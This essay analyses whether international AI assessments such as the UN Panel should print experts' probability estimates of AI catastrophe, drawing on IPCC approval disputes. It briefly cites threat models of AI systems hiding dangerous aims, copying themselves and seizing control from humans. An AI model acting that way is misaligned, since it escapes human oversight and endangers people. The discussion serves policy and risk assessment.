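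An assessment could print an attributed range like this one for catastrophe. The event has no close precedent, two groups disagree about it, and the writers report both medians without choosing between them. But in the section on loss of control they give no probabilities, and write that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible while others consider them implausible. A person who thinks the chance is 1% could be in either camp, depending on what they mean by "plausible".

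The UN Panel divided its subjects in a similar way. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Panel notes that economic forecasts for AI "span an order of magnitude". The forecasts it lists range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates all work. It then cites a large elicitation that "anchors" the median for AI's contribution to US productivity at about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI progresses rapidly.

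The Panel writes that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act. It doesn't give a starting point, so this would be true if the chance rose from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 5% to 20%. The Panel also lists areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, and loss of control isn't among them, although it offers the list only as examples. An official could learn from that list that scientists are unsure about AI's effect on productivity without learning that they are also unsure about the risk of loss of control.

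### Whether the difference is principled

Both bodies print experts' forecasts on some questions but use only words for loss of control. The best defence of this is that people can check the other forecasts, while no similar test is available for a forecast of extinction. For example, the experts' median forecast for 2030 was a FrontierMath score of 75%, and according to the UN Panel the leading score had reached 88% by 2026 (the two figures may cover slightly different sets of problems). Readers now know that these forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics.

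But the two groups of questions don't divide cleanly into those that can be checked and those that can't. To measure AI's contribution to productivity, economists have to compare actual growth with an estimate of what growth would have been without AI. The Panel itself warns that AI's economic effects will remain hard to measure unless governments update their statistics. Whether two years have brought six years' worth of AI progress also depends on how one measures progress.

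A second defence is that some forecasts have more data behind them. Economists have long records of productivity growth and have studied how electricity and computers affected it. That is a good reason to trust a productivity forecast more than a catastrophe forecast. But it doesn't explain why Bengio and colleagues printed the 20% and 8% for a sudden acceleration in AI research, which has no such record either.

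The Panel printed economic forecasts that varied widely, so the size of the disagreement can't be the reason. A lack of published estimates can't be the reason either, because the tournament's figures for catastrophe were available to both bodies.

The remaining worry is that a probability of human extinction would overshadow everything else in the report. This is reasonable, but it concerns how people will use the number, not how good the number is. Authors who leave out a figure for this reason should say so.

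Treating loss of control differently is therefore defensible, but neither body seems to have applied a consistent rule. A clear rule might be to print elicited probabilities only for events that people can check within ten years, or only where a record of similar events exists. The second rule would exclude the forecast of a sudden acceleration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that repeats the 2025 description of expert disagreement, proposes estimating how likely each of the most promising methods for controlling AI systems is to succeed. Those estimates could meet a stricter standard because researchers can at least test the methods in experiments, which they can't do with extinction.

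### Whether attribution avoids endorsement

Reporting a range is logically distinct from endorsing it, because "the median expert said 5%" can be true whatever the real risk is. But an author can imply endorsement through other choices besides stating the figure.

An author must choose which estimates to report. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes three from a Wikipedia list: 50% for Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, and 80% for Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI safety bill. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) covers a wider range, from 0% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. It also reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting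 for about 3 percentage points of that.

Readers can draw very different conclusions from properly attributed numbers. Someone who read the first paper would conclude that experts think catastrophe is at least as likely as not, while someone who saw only the Metaculus figure would think it quite improbable. Even the figure for one person depends on the source, since the Axios list gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%.

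Including estimates also implies that they are worth reading. An assessment wouldn't print a survey of taxi drivers' views on extinction, even with clear attribution. By including AI researchers' estimates, the authors tell governments that these are relevant to the risk. That is weaker than endorsing the number, but a member who thinks researchers know nothing about the question could reasonably object to it. Applying one published rule to every study would stop authors from choosing the figures they like, but they would still be implying that the estimates are relevant.

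Attributed figures can also change meaning when they are reused. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reprints the 5% median from the 2022 AI Impacts survey with the number of respondents and the wording of the result, but the table's title, "Various assessments of the level of risk from advanced AI", presents a record of opinion as an assessment of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further and builds scenarios to fit named people's estimates. It acknowledges that its inputs are rough guesses only vaguely linked to what those people think. Because the inputs were chosen to reproduce the estimates, the scenarios can't provide independent support for them.

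The UN Panel's report gives its 1.2% productivity figure two different meanings and attributes it to two different groups. In the main text, it is AI's contribution to productivity growth, and the forecasters include AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. In a footnote, it is the economists' median for productivity growth, with no mention of AI's share. The verb "anchors" also suggests that the Panel was doing more than reporting, because it makes one study's median the reference point for a range of rival forecasts.

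Anchoring affects readers too, a criticism Oppenheimer and his colleagues made of the IPCC's sea-level figures in 2007. An official who reads "2% to 12%" and needs one number will probably pick something near the middle, such as 7%, which no study found. A median printed in an official assessment may also influence the experts who respond to later surveys. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups forecast that they would change their own estimates noticeably if their peers' views on AI risk shifted over the following years. If later respondents move towards the printed median, the next assessment team could mistake their agreement for new evidence.

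The 2024 interim report gave no probabilities, and Computer Weekly's headline, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, summarized it accurately, though the article listed loss of control beside unemployment and terrorism and left out the three positions. Axios led its story on the Delphi study with the one-in-five figure. Two articles don't prove much, but a number gives a journalist a simpler story than a disagreement does.

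If a reported range turns out to be wrong, attributing it to its sources means the assessment's authors haven't made a false statement, but readers may still form a false belief. The authors can reduce that risk by including every eligible study, naming the event in the same sentence as its estimated probability, and stating that they don't endorse the range.

### Whether leaving the number out is neutral

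Omitting a probability of catastrophe may mislead readers if the assessment gives probabilities for other outcomes. When a report includes forecasts for mathematics scores and productivity, a reader may reasonably ask why there is none for the worst outcome, and might conclude that the scientists didn't consider it likely enough to quantify. The argument that authors who give no probability can't mislead anyone about it would be more convincing if the assessments contained no probabilities at all.

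*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a related tendency to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, even though an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. Readers with this tendency need to know whether "uncertain likelihood" could mean 5%. If they take it to mean "practically zero", omitting the range has misled them.

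Other readers will err in the opposite direction. Phrases such as "catastrophic outcomes" and "extreme severity" may lead a worried official to imagine a 50% chance, and a survey median of 5% would then reassure them. Before the event at Harvard, half the audience put the chance of catastrophe at about that much or more. Leaving the number out lets people keep whatever figure they started with, so it doesn't push everyone the same way.

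An assessment can reduce this problem by stating that it gives no probability and explaining why. The 2024 interim report did so, citing the lack of an agreed method. The 2025 edition warned against taking comfort from the uncertainty, because if AI progresses extremely fast and systems learn to hide dangerous aims, waiting until the risk is clear may not leave enough time to prepare. A reader who sees both statements is less likely to take the missing number as reassurance. They still won't know that many experts would give a figure of several percent, although an assessment is supposed to report the state of expert opinion.

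### Three draft sentences

The choice is easier to judge by comparing draft wordings. Each of these drafts concerns the event covered by both the tournament and the LEAP survey, and the 5% in the first is a placeholder for whatever figure a panel might settle on.

- "The probability that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 is about 5%."
- "Forecasters and AI experts have given median estimates of 2% to 12% for a catastrophe of this kind (low confidence)."
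- "Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is."

The draft that adopts 5% is the clearest, and a finance ministry could put that figure straight into a cost-benefit calculation. But nobody has evidence that favours 5% over 0.5%, and members who think the probability is 1% or 30% couldn't honestly sign the draft.

The words "low confidence" make the attributed range ambiguous, although it looks safer. The panel can be highly confident that the studies found these medians, because anyone can look them up, but it doubts whether the medians are good forecasts. A reader used to climate reports might conclude that the panel itself puts the risk at 2% to 12%, with low confidence. That would be an imprecise probability of the panel's own, which it meant to avoid giving. Under the IPCC's rules, the panel couldn't assign a confidence level here, because the evidence is limited and agreement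 is low.

The range also hides the reasons for its width. The 2% and 12% in the tournament came from different groups, while the 2% and 10% in LEAP came from one group under different assumptions. A more careful version would be:

In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe a 2% chance and the median AI expert 12%. In a 2026 survey, the median expert gave it 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Individual answers varied much more than these medians. The Panel reports these figures as opinions and does not adopt them as estimates of the risk.

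This passage no longer contains a range. It gives the group and conditions for each number, so there is little reason to join the lowest to the highest. Readers can also see that some of the difference depends on how fast AI progresses. The drawback is that the passage takes four sentences after defining the event, and an editor who needs one sentence will be tempted to restore "2% to 12%".

"Experts disagree" is the easiest wording for a report's authors to agree on, but the least informative, because it would be equally true if the estimates ran from 0.001% to 0.1% or from 10% to 90%. It is much more useful if the report also explains what the experts disagree about. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main points: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society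 will respond. They also found that the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would change their estimates if AI systems demonstrated dangerous capabilities in the real world. Whichever group a government believes, it could act on that finding by paying for independent tests.

A panel could test these drafts before publishing any of them by showing each version to a different random group of officials and asking what probability they think the panel itself would give. If officials who read the longer attributed passage named a figure as readily as those who read the adopted 5%, the disclaimer would have failed. If those who read only "experts disagree" mostly answered "close to zero", then leaving the numbers out would also have led officials to attribute to the panel an estimate it hadn't given.

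## Whether such a passage could survive government line-by-line approval

Governments do not approve the text of any current AI assessment, so how delegates would treat the three drafts is hypothetical. The question could become practical if the General Assembly revisits the UN Panel's terms of reference in 2027. The IPCC's records show fairly well how governments treat numbers they dislike.

### How an approval session works

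Much of the editing happens before governments meet to approve the text. The scientists who draft an IPCC summary send it to governments and revise it in response to their written comments. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) reports 886 changes to one 2014 summary after governments first saw it. The scientists had made 598 of them before the delegates met, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation.

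According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, authors also use the comments to work out which statements they can defend and which cross a government's "red line". This may lead them to censor themselves. A probability of catastrophe could therefore disappear from a draft without any delegate objecting to it in public.

The approval session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the draft and highlight the passage under discussion, and the passage's authors join the chair on the podium to explain the evidence. Delegates then ask questions and propose changes. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, the chair keeps pressing delegates for concrete wording, which the passage's authors check against the long chapters behind the summary. If only a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair sends them into a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room or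 in a corridor. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, a separate meeting with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resulting wording returns to the full session, which agrees to it when nobody else asks to speak.

The authors can refuse a change that the chapters don't support, and De Pryck writes that the IPCC could not override them without drawing severe criticism. But they can't force governments to keep a sentence. In 2014, when delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed the next day. Such a threat works only if the authors are willing to leave and the governments want them to stay.

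When a sentence is disputed, the delegates and authors often find new wording. If they can't, the IPCC's rules allow the disagreement to be recorded in a footnote or the minutes, though delegates dislike seeing their country named in a summary. They can also agree to cut the sentence from the summary, though the material may remain in the chapters. Sometimes they also remove the reference that would have told readers where to find it.

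The threat of a footnote works best against a country that objects alone. At a 1995 session, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection to a sentence when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Two large countries acting together are much harder to move, as the approval of the 2007 summary on climate impacts showed.

### The dispute over "very high confidence"

In April 2007, delegates met in Brussels to approve that summary. The draft stated with "very high confidence", which under the rules of the time meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) records that China, with Saudi Arabia's support, wanted to lower the confidence level to "high confidence", or about 8 in 10. The United States and several European countries opposed the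 change.

The authors explained that several independent lines of evidence supported the same conclusion and each deserved high confidence, so together they deserved more. China replied that scientists in its delegation disagreed. The authors then asked for a footnote giving their own view if the word "very" was removed, and formally protested. Near the end of the session, the United States suggested deleting the confidence level and keeping the rest of the sentence. Japan still wanted a footnote, which the authors strongly supported, but the final text has neither a footnote nor a confidence level.

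The compromise let everyone accept the sentence, but it removed the grade showing how sure the scientists were. The authors had blocked a lower grade, which would have misstated their view, but they couldn't stop governments from removing the grade altogether.

The short summary also lost other numbers in Brussels, according to *Scientists*, an Associated Press account carried by Fox News that compared the draft with the final text. "Hundreds of millions" of potential flood victims became "many millions", and a reference to as many as 120 million people at risk of hunger disappeared. The longer technical summary, which diplomats don't edit, still gave ranges for water shortages and hunger that the short summary left out.

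### The burning embers

The closest IPCC precedent for a catastrophe estimate may be the "burning embers" diagram in the 2001 report, which uses coloured bars to show risks rising with global temperature. *Threshold, budget and deadline* traces the diagram to an effort to inform discussions about how much warming would be dangerous. Experts decide where the colours change by weighing the evidence, not by applying a formula, so the bars show judgements even though they look like measurements.

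Authors prepared an updated version of the diagram for the 2007 report. When delegates met in Brussels, Germany, Austria and Spain asked to include it, Switzerland called it too vague, and Italy replied that policymakers already knew it from the previous report. The United States asked for more time and suggested moving it to the synthesis report, due that November. The delegates left it out. The journalist Andrew Revkin, quoted in Grist, named the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents. Some scientists also thought the diagram's bars were too vague or subjective, according to *Climate ‘Embers’ Burning Brighter* (2009).

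In November, the governments met in Valencia to approve the synthesis report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 27th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2007) reports that a contact group met seven times to discuss the "reasons for concern" that the bars illustrate. Belgium asked for a graphic, but the authors said it would be difficult to produce, and the delegates accepted one about ecosystems instead. The governments approved text stating that the reasons for concern had become stronger since 2001, so they accepted the experts' judgement in words but left out the graphic.

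The scientists published the updated diagram in a journal in 2009, and its bars returned to an IPCC summary in 2014. The box containing them had a third more text in the final version than in the draft that governments reviewed. Journal publication may have helped, since authors could now point to a peer-reviewed paper. So a government that refuses a passage in one assessment may accept it in the next.

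### When the evidence is not the problem

The burning embers diagram was vulnerable because it relied on judgement, but governments also cut well-documented facts. From the draft of the IPCC's 2014 summary on reducing emissions, they removed figures showing how much countries emitted when grouped by income. A country's classification affected how much it was expected to do in international climate negotiations, and governments were preparing for what became the Paris Agreement. Several large developing countries would have looked more responsible for emissions under the income grouping than under the old one.

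National Geographic (2014), citing David Victor, one of the authors, lists Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. A contact group met over three days without reaching agreement. The delegates then deleted the figures, the related paragraphs and any reference to the relevant chapter material. Navroz Dubash and two fellow authors described the grouping of countries as "perhaps the single most contentious issue". Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx discussed the dispute in Science, where Victor and other authors published the deleted figures.

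At the same session, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, who had helped write it, sent the IPCC's leadership a letter of complaint and posted it on his blog with the deleted text. Other scientists learned what had happened from these protests, but nothing was restored to the summary.

De Pryck and Hughes conclude in *Intergovernmental Expert Organizations as pre-negotiation sites* that the most controversial items in IPCC sessions are those that could affect climate negotiations or that some governments find unacceptable. By that standard, a survey of opinions about extinction might be less controversial than a table of emissions, because it doesn't sort countries into groups with different duties. It would become more controversial if governments began negotiating limits on AI.

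Contested numbers can survive approval if the drafters have prepared for the dispute. In 2013, a draft IPCC summary described a "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a given level. Yeo, in *Chinese government objected to scientists including carbon budget in IPCC Summary*, reports that China considered the figure too uncertain for a summary. *Changing climate change* adds that Saudi Arabia and Brazil also opposed references to cumulative emissions, and that the budget was reportedly the last item the delegates approved. The drafters had heard that resistance was likely and had prepared support for each sentence. By Mach and colleagues' count, the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275 during the review.

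### A summary that governments never approved

Governments also negotiate the summary of the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook* line by line. In October 2025, delegates spent five days on the summary of the seventh edition. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and the meeting ended without consensus or an approved text.

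e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* describes the report as the work of 287 scientists from 82 countries who were unwilling to change their findings. Russia and Iran also opposed the conclusions, while the United Kingdom criticised the obstruction in a statement on behalf of 28 other countries. The organisers published the full report without a summary for policymakers. UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook* refers to an accompanying executive summary, but this doesn't carry the governments' agreement.

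The authors kept their findings intact, and readers can still use them. But under a consensus rule, a handful of delegations denied every other government an approved summary. In *We need stronger international cooperation, not less*, an interview from the University of Bern's Centre for Development and Environment, the interviewee called this an "unprecedented and troubling vulnerability" and noted that the objections could be about procedure rather than evidence. Anyone writing an AI assessment would have to consider whether one sentence about extinction was worth the risk of losing the whole summary.

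### What the United States and China have said

The governments of the United States and China would matter most in an AI session. The United Nations reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, and that companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

Both governments have accepted in writing that AI could be catastrophic. They signed the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentions "unintended issues of control". In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published a more specific AI safety framework, which warns of systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. Neither document gives a probability.

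The US government changed its approach after the 2024 election. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The General Assembly had created the UN Panel by consensus a month earlier. When it appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against the appointments and China voted in favour. The United States called the Panel an overreach, which was an objection to the UN's authority rather than a claim that loss of control is improbable.

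The Panel has two members from each country, but their support for a finding doesn't commit their governments to it. The Panel's preliminary report states that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", which is a stronger statement than either government's position on the Panel would suggest. Governments had no approval session in which they could have tried to soften that sentence.

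How China or the United States would react to a probability estimate is partly a guess. China has supported the Panel and has described loss of control as a danger, but in climate sessions it has repeatedly objected to specific quantities and confidence levels. The United States defended the authors' confidence level in 2007 and then proposed deleting it. The Japan Times (2023) reports that both countries, along with Saudi Arabia, significantly altered the IPCC's 2023 synthesis summary. Those disputes concerned energy and emissions, and the governments have different interests in AI.

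### The draft that adopts 5%

The first of the three drafts would probably fail before any delegate mentioned national interests. Someone would ask which chapter supports 5% rather than 0.5%, and the authors would have no good answer. Even a government that liked the figure couldn't keep it in, because authors aren't supposed to accept claims that the chapters don't support.

Suppose the authors had put 5% in a chapter anyway. One delegation might then propose "1% to 10%" and another "less than 1%", and a contact group might settle on something in between. The result would describe the negotiators' positions, not the evidence. The authors would have to reject it for the same reason they should have left out the 5%.

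The easiest compromise would be to delete the number and keep the rest, as in Brussels. The sentence might then read, "AI could cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100." Anyone who accepts that the event is possible could agree to this, whether they think the chance is 0.01% or 50%. Readers might find it more alarming than the original, because it omits the authors' view that the event is unlikely.

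### The attributed figures

The longer version of the second draft attributes each median to the tournament or the LEAP survey and disclaims endorsement. Its drafters could defend it much more easily because, as with the carbon budget, they could show where each number came from. No delegation could honestly deny that the studies found these medians, so any objection would have to be about whether the medians belong in a summary.

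Governments could object to the passage's sources. In Brussels, several European governments wanted to cite the Stern Review, a British government study that estimated losses from climate change at 10% of economic output or more. The United States asked why a study without peer review should be included, and Brazil warned that citing it would set a precedent. Supporters replied that it would look strange to ignore such a prominent estimate. The approved summary gives losses of 1% to 5% and doesn't mention the Stern Review's figures. The tournament's results have appeared in a journal, but the LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's own report, so a delegation that wanted to weaken the passage could start by challenging those figures.

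Governments might also object that such uncertain numbers don't belong in a short summary. In 2007, the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and India argued that a table of climate impacts should include only high-confidence findings. A lead author answered that the table also had to cover uncertain events with large impacts, because risk is probability multiplied by impact. South Africa, Germany and others agreed. Later that year, governments approved a medium-confidence statement that about 20–30% of the species assessed so far were likely to face an increased risk of extinction if warming exceeded 1.5–2.5°C. Governments can accept even low confidence when the possible harm is severe, as they did in the approved sentence on sea level. Uncertainty alone might not exclude the passage.

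The LEAP survey's comparison between slow and rapid AI progress is one of the most scientifically useful parts of the passage, but it would also be the most serious political problem. A delegate could easily read it as advice to slow down, and the United States and China have the most to lose from that advice.

The Valencia session suggests how such a dispute might go. A sentence in the draft summary referred to risks that limiting global warming would reduce. The United States wanted to describe them only as impacts associated with different temperatures, even though the sentence described the benefit of limiting warming without recommending it. An author called the original point one of the report's fundamental new findings, and France and Germany opposed deleting it. The IPCC's chair concluded that no consensus was possible, and the sentence was deleted. Germany had its opposition recorded.

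If delegates removed only the LEAP sentence, the passage would be worse than either the full version or no passage at all. Readers would see only the older tournament figures, with no indication that the pace of AI progress matters. If delegates removed the disclaimer, the Panel would appear to have adopted the figures. The authors should therefore tell governments beforehand that the four sentences are a single finding. The authors could then reject a partial deletion as a distortion of the chapter, but they couldn't prevent governments from removing the whole passage.

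The shorter version, a range labelled "low confidence", would be even easier to damage. In Brussels, the governments agreed to drop the confidence label. If they did the same here, readers would see the range without any warning about its quality.

Governments might be more willing to approve the passage as part of a bargain over the whole summary. De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, found that participants in the 2014 synthesis session reached consensus on the document as a whole and not on its individual statements. A developing country might care little about catastrophe estimates but accept them in a summary that also covered its lack of computing power. Without such a bargain, the full passage would most likely go in a chapter, with a sentence in the summary pointing to it.

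### The sentence that experts disagree

The sentence "Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is" would have the best chance of approval, because delegations with opposite views could accept it and the authors could easily support it from the chapters.

Governments that oppose new rules on AI might welcome the sentence because they could use the uncertainty it reports to argue for delay. De Pryck cites observers who documented Saudi and American attempts to delay climate action this way in the IPCC's early years. More worried governments would probably ask for a second sentence warning that uncertainty is not evidence of safety, and they might also want the report to give the reasons for the disagreement.

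Government approval might improve the draft by adding an explanation of what the experts disagree about. Recent IPCC summaries have grown by 17% to 53% between the version governments review and the final text. Mach and colleagues found that changes made in the 2014 session they studied often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy.

### What governments' agreement is worth

The case for approval is that governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have agreed to. After the Brussels session, the UN's top climate official, Yvo de Boer, defended the weaker wording, saying that "in exchange the countries are bound to this". Campaigners have used approved IPCC summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. De Pryck also writes that most government comments make the text clearer and sometimes provide a useful check on abstract statements.

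But approval binds governments less firmly than de Boer suggested, because a government can approve a text and later decline to support it. In 2018, after approving the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States asked for a statement in the minutes that its approval did not imply endorsement of all the findings. That December it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in blocking UN climate negotiators from "welcoming" the report, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*.

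Government approval also adds more to some sentences than to others. If the United States and China agreed that no reliable method exists for controlling highly autonomous AI, each would find it harder to deny this later, and other governments could hold them to it. Their agreement would add very little to the survey medians, which anyone can look up. Bargaining away a clear finding about control to keep survey figures in a summary makes little sense.

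Officials would mostly see the approved summary, though, so many would learn about figures left in a chapter from news stories that omit the conditions. *The Politics of Approval* notes that IPCC authors expect only reviewers, colleagues and students to read a chapter in full. A specific reference to the chapter in the summary would help, so the assessment's authors should defend it even if they give up the numbers.

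Approval would also slow the assessment. The UN Panel intends to update its work throughout the year and to issue short briefs as AI develops. Each brief would need a government review and a negotiating session before publication. If a new survey or a serious accident changed experts' estimates during that time, governments would be negotiating over figures the authors knew were out of date.
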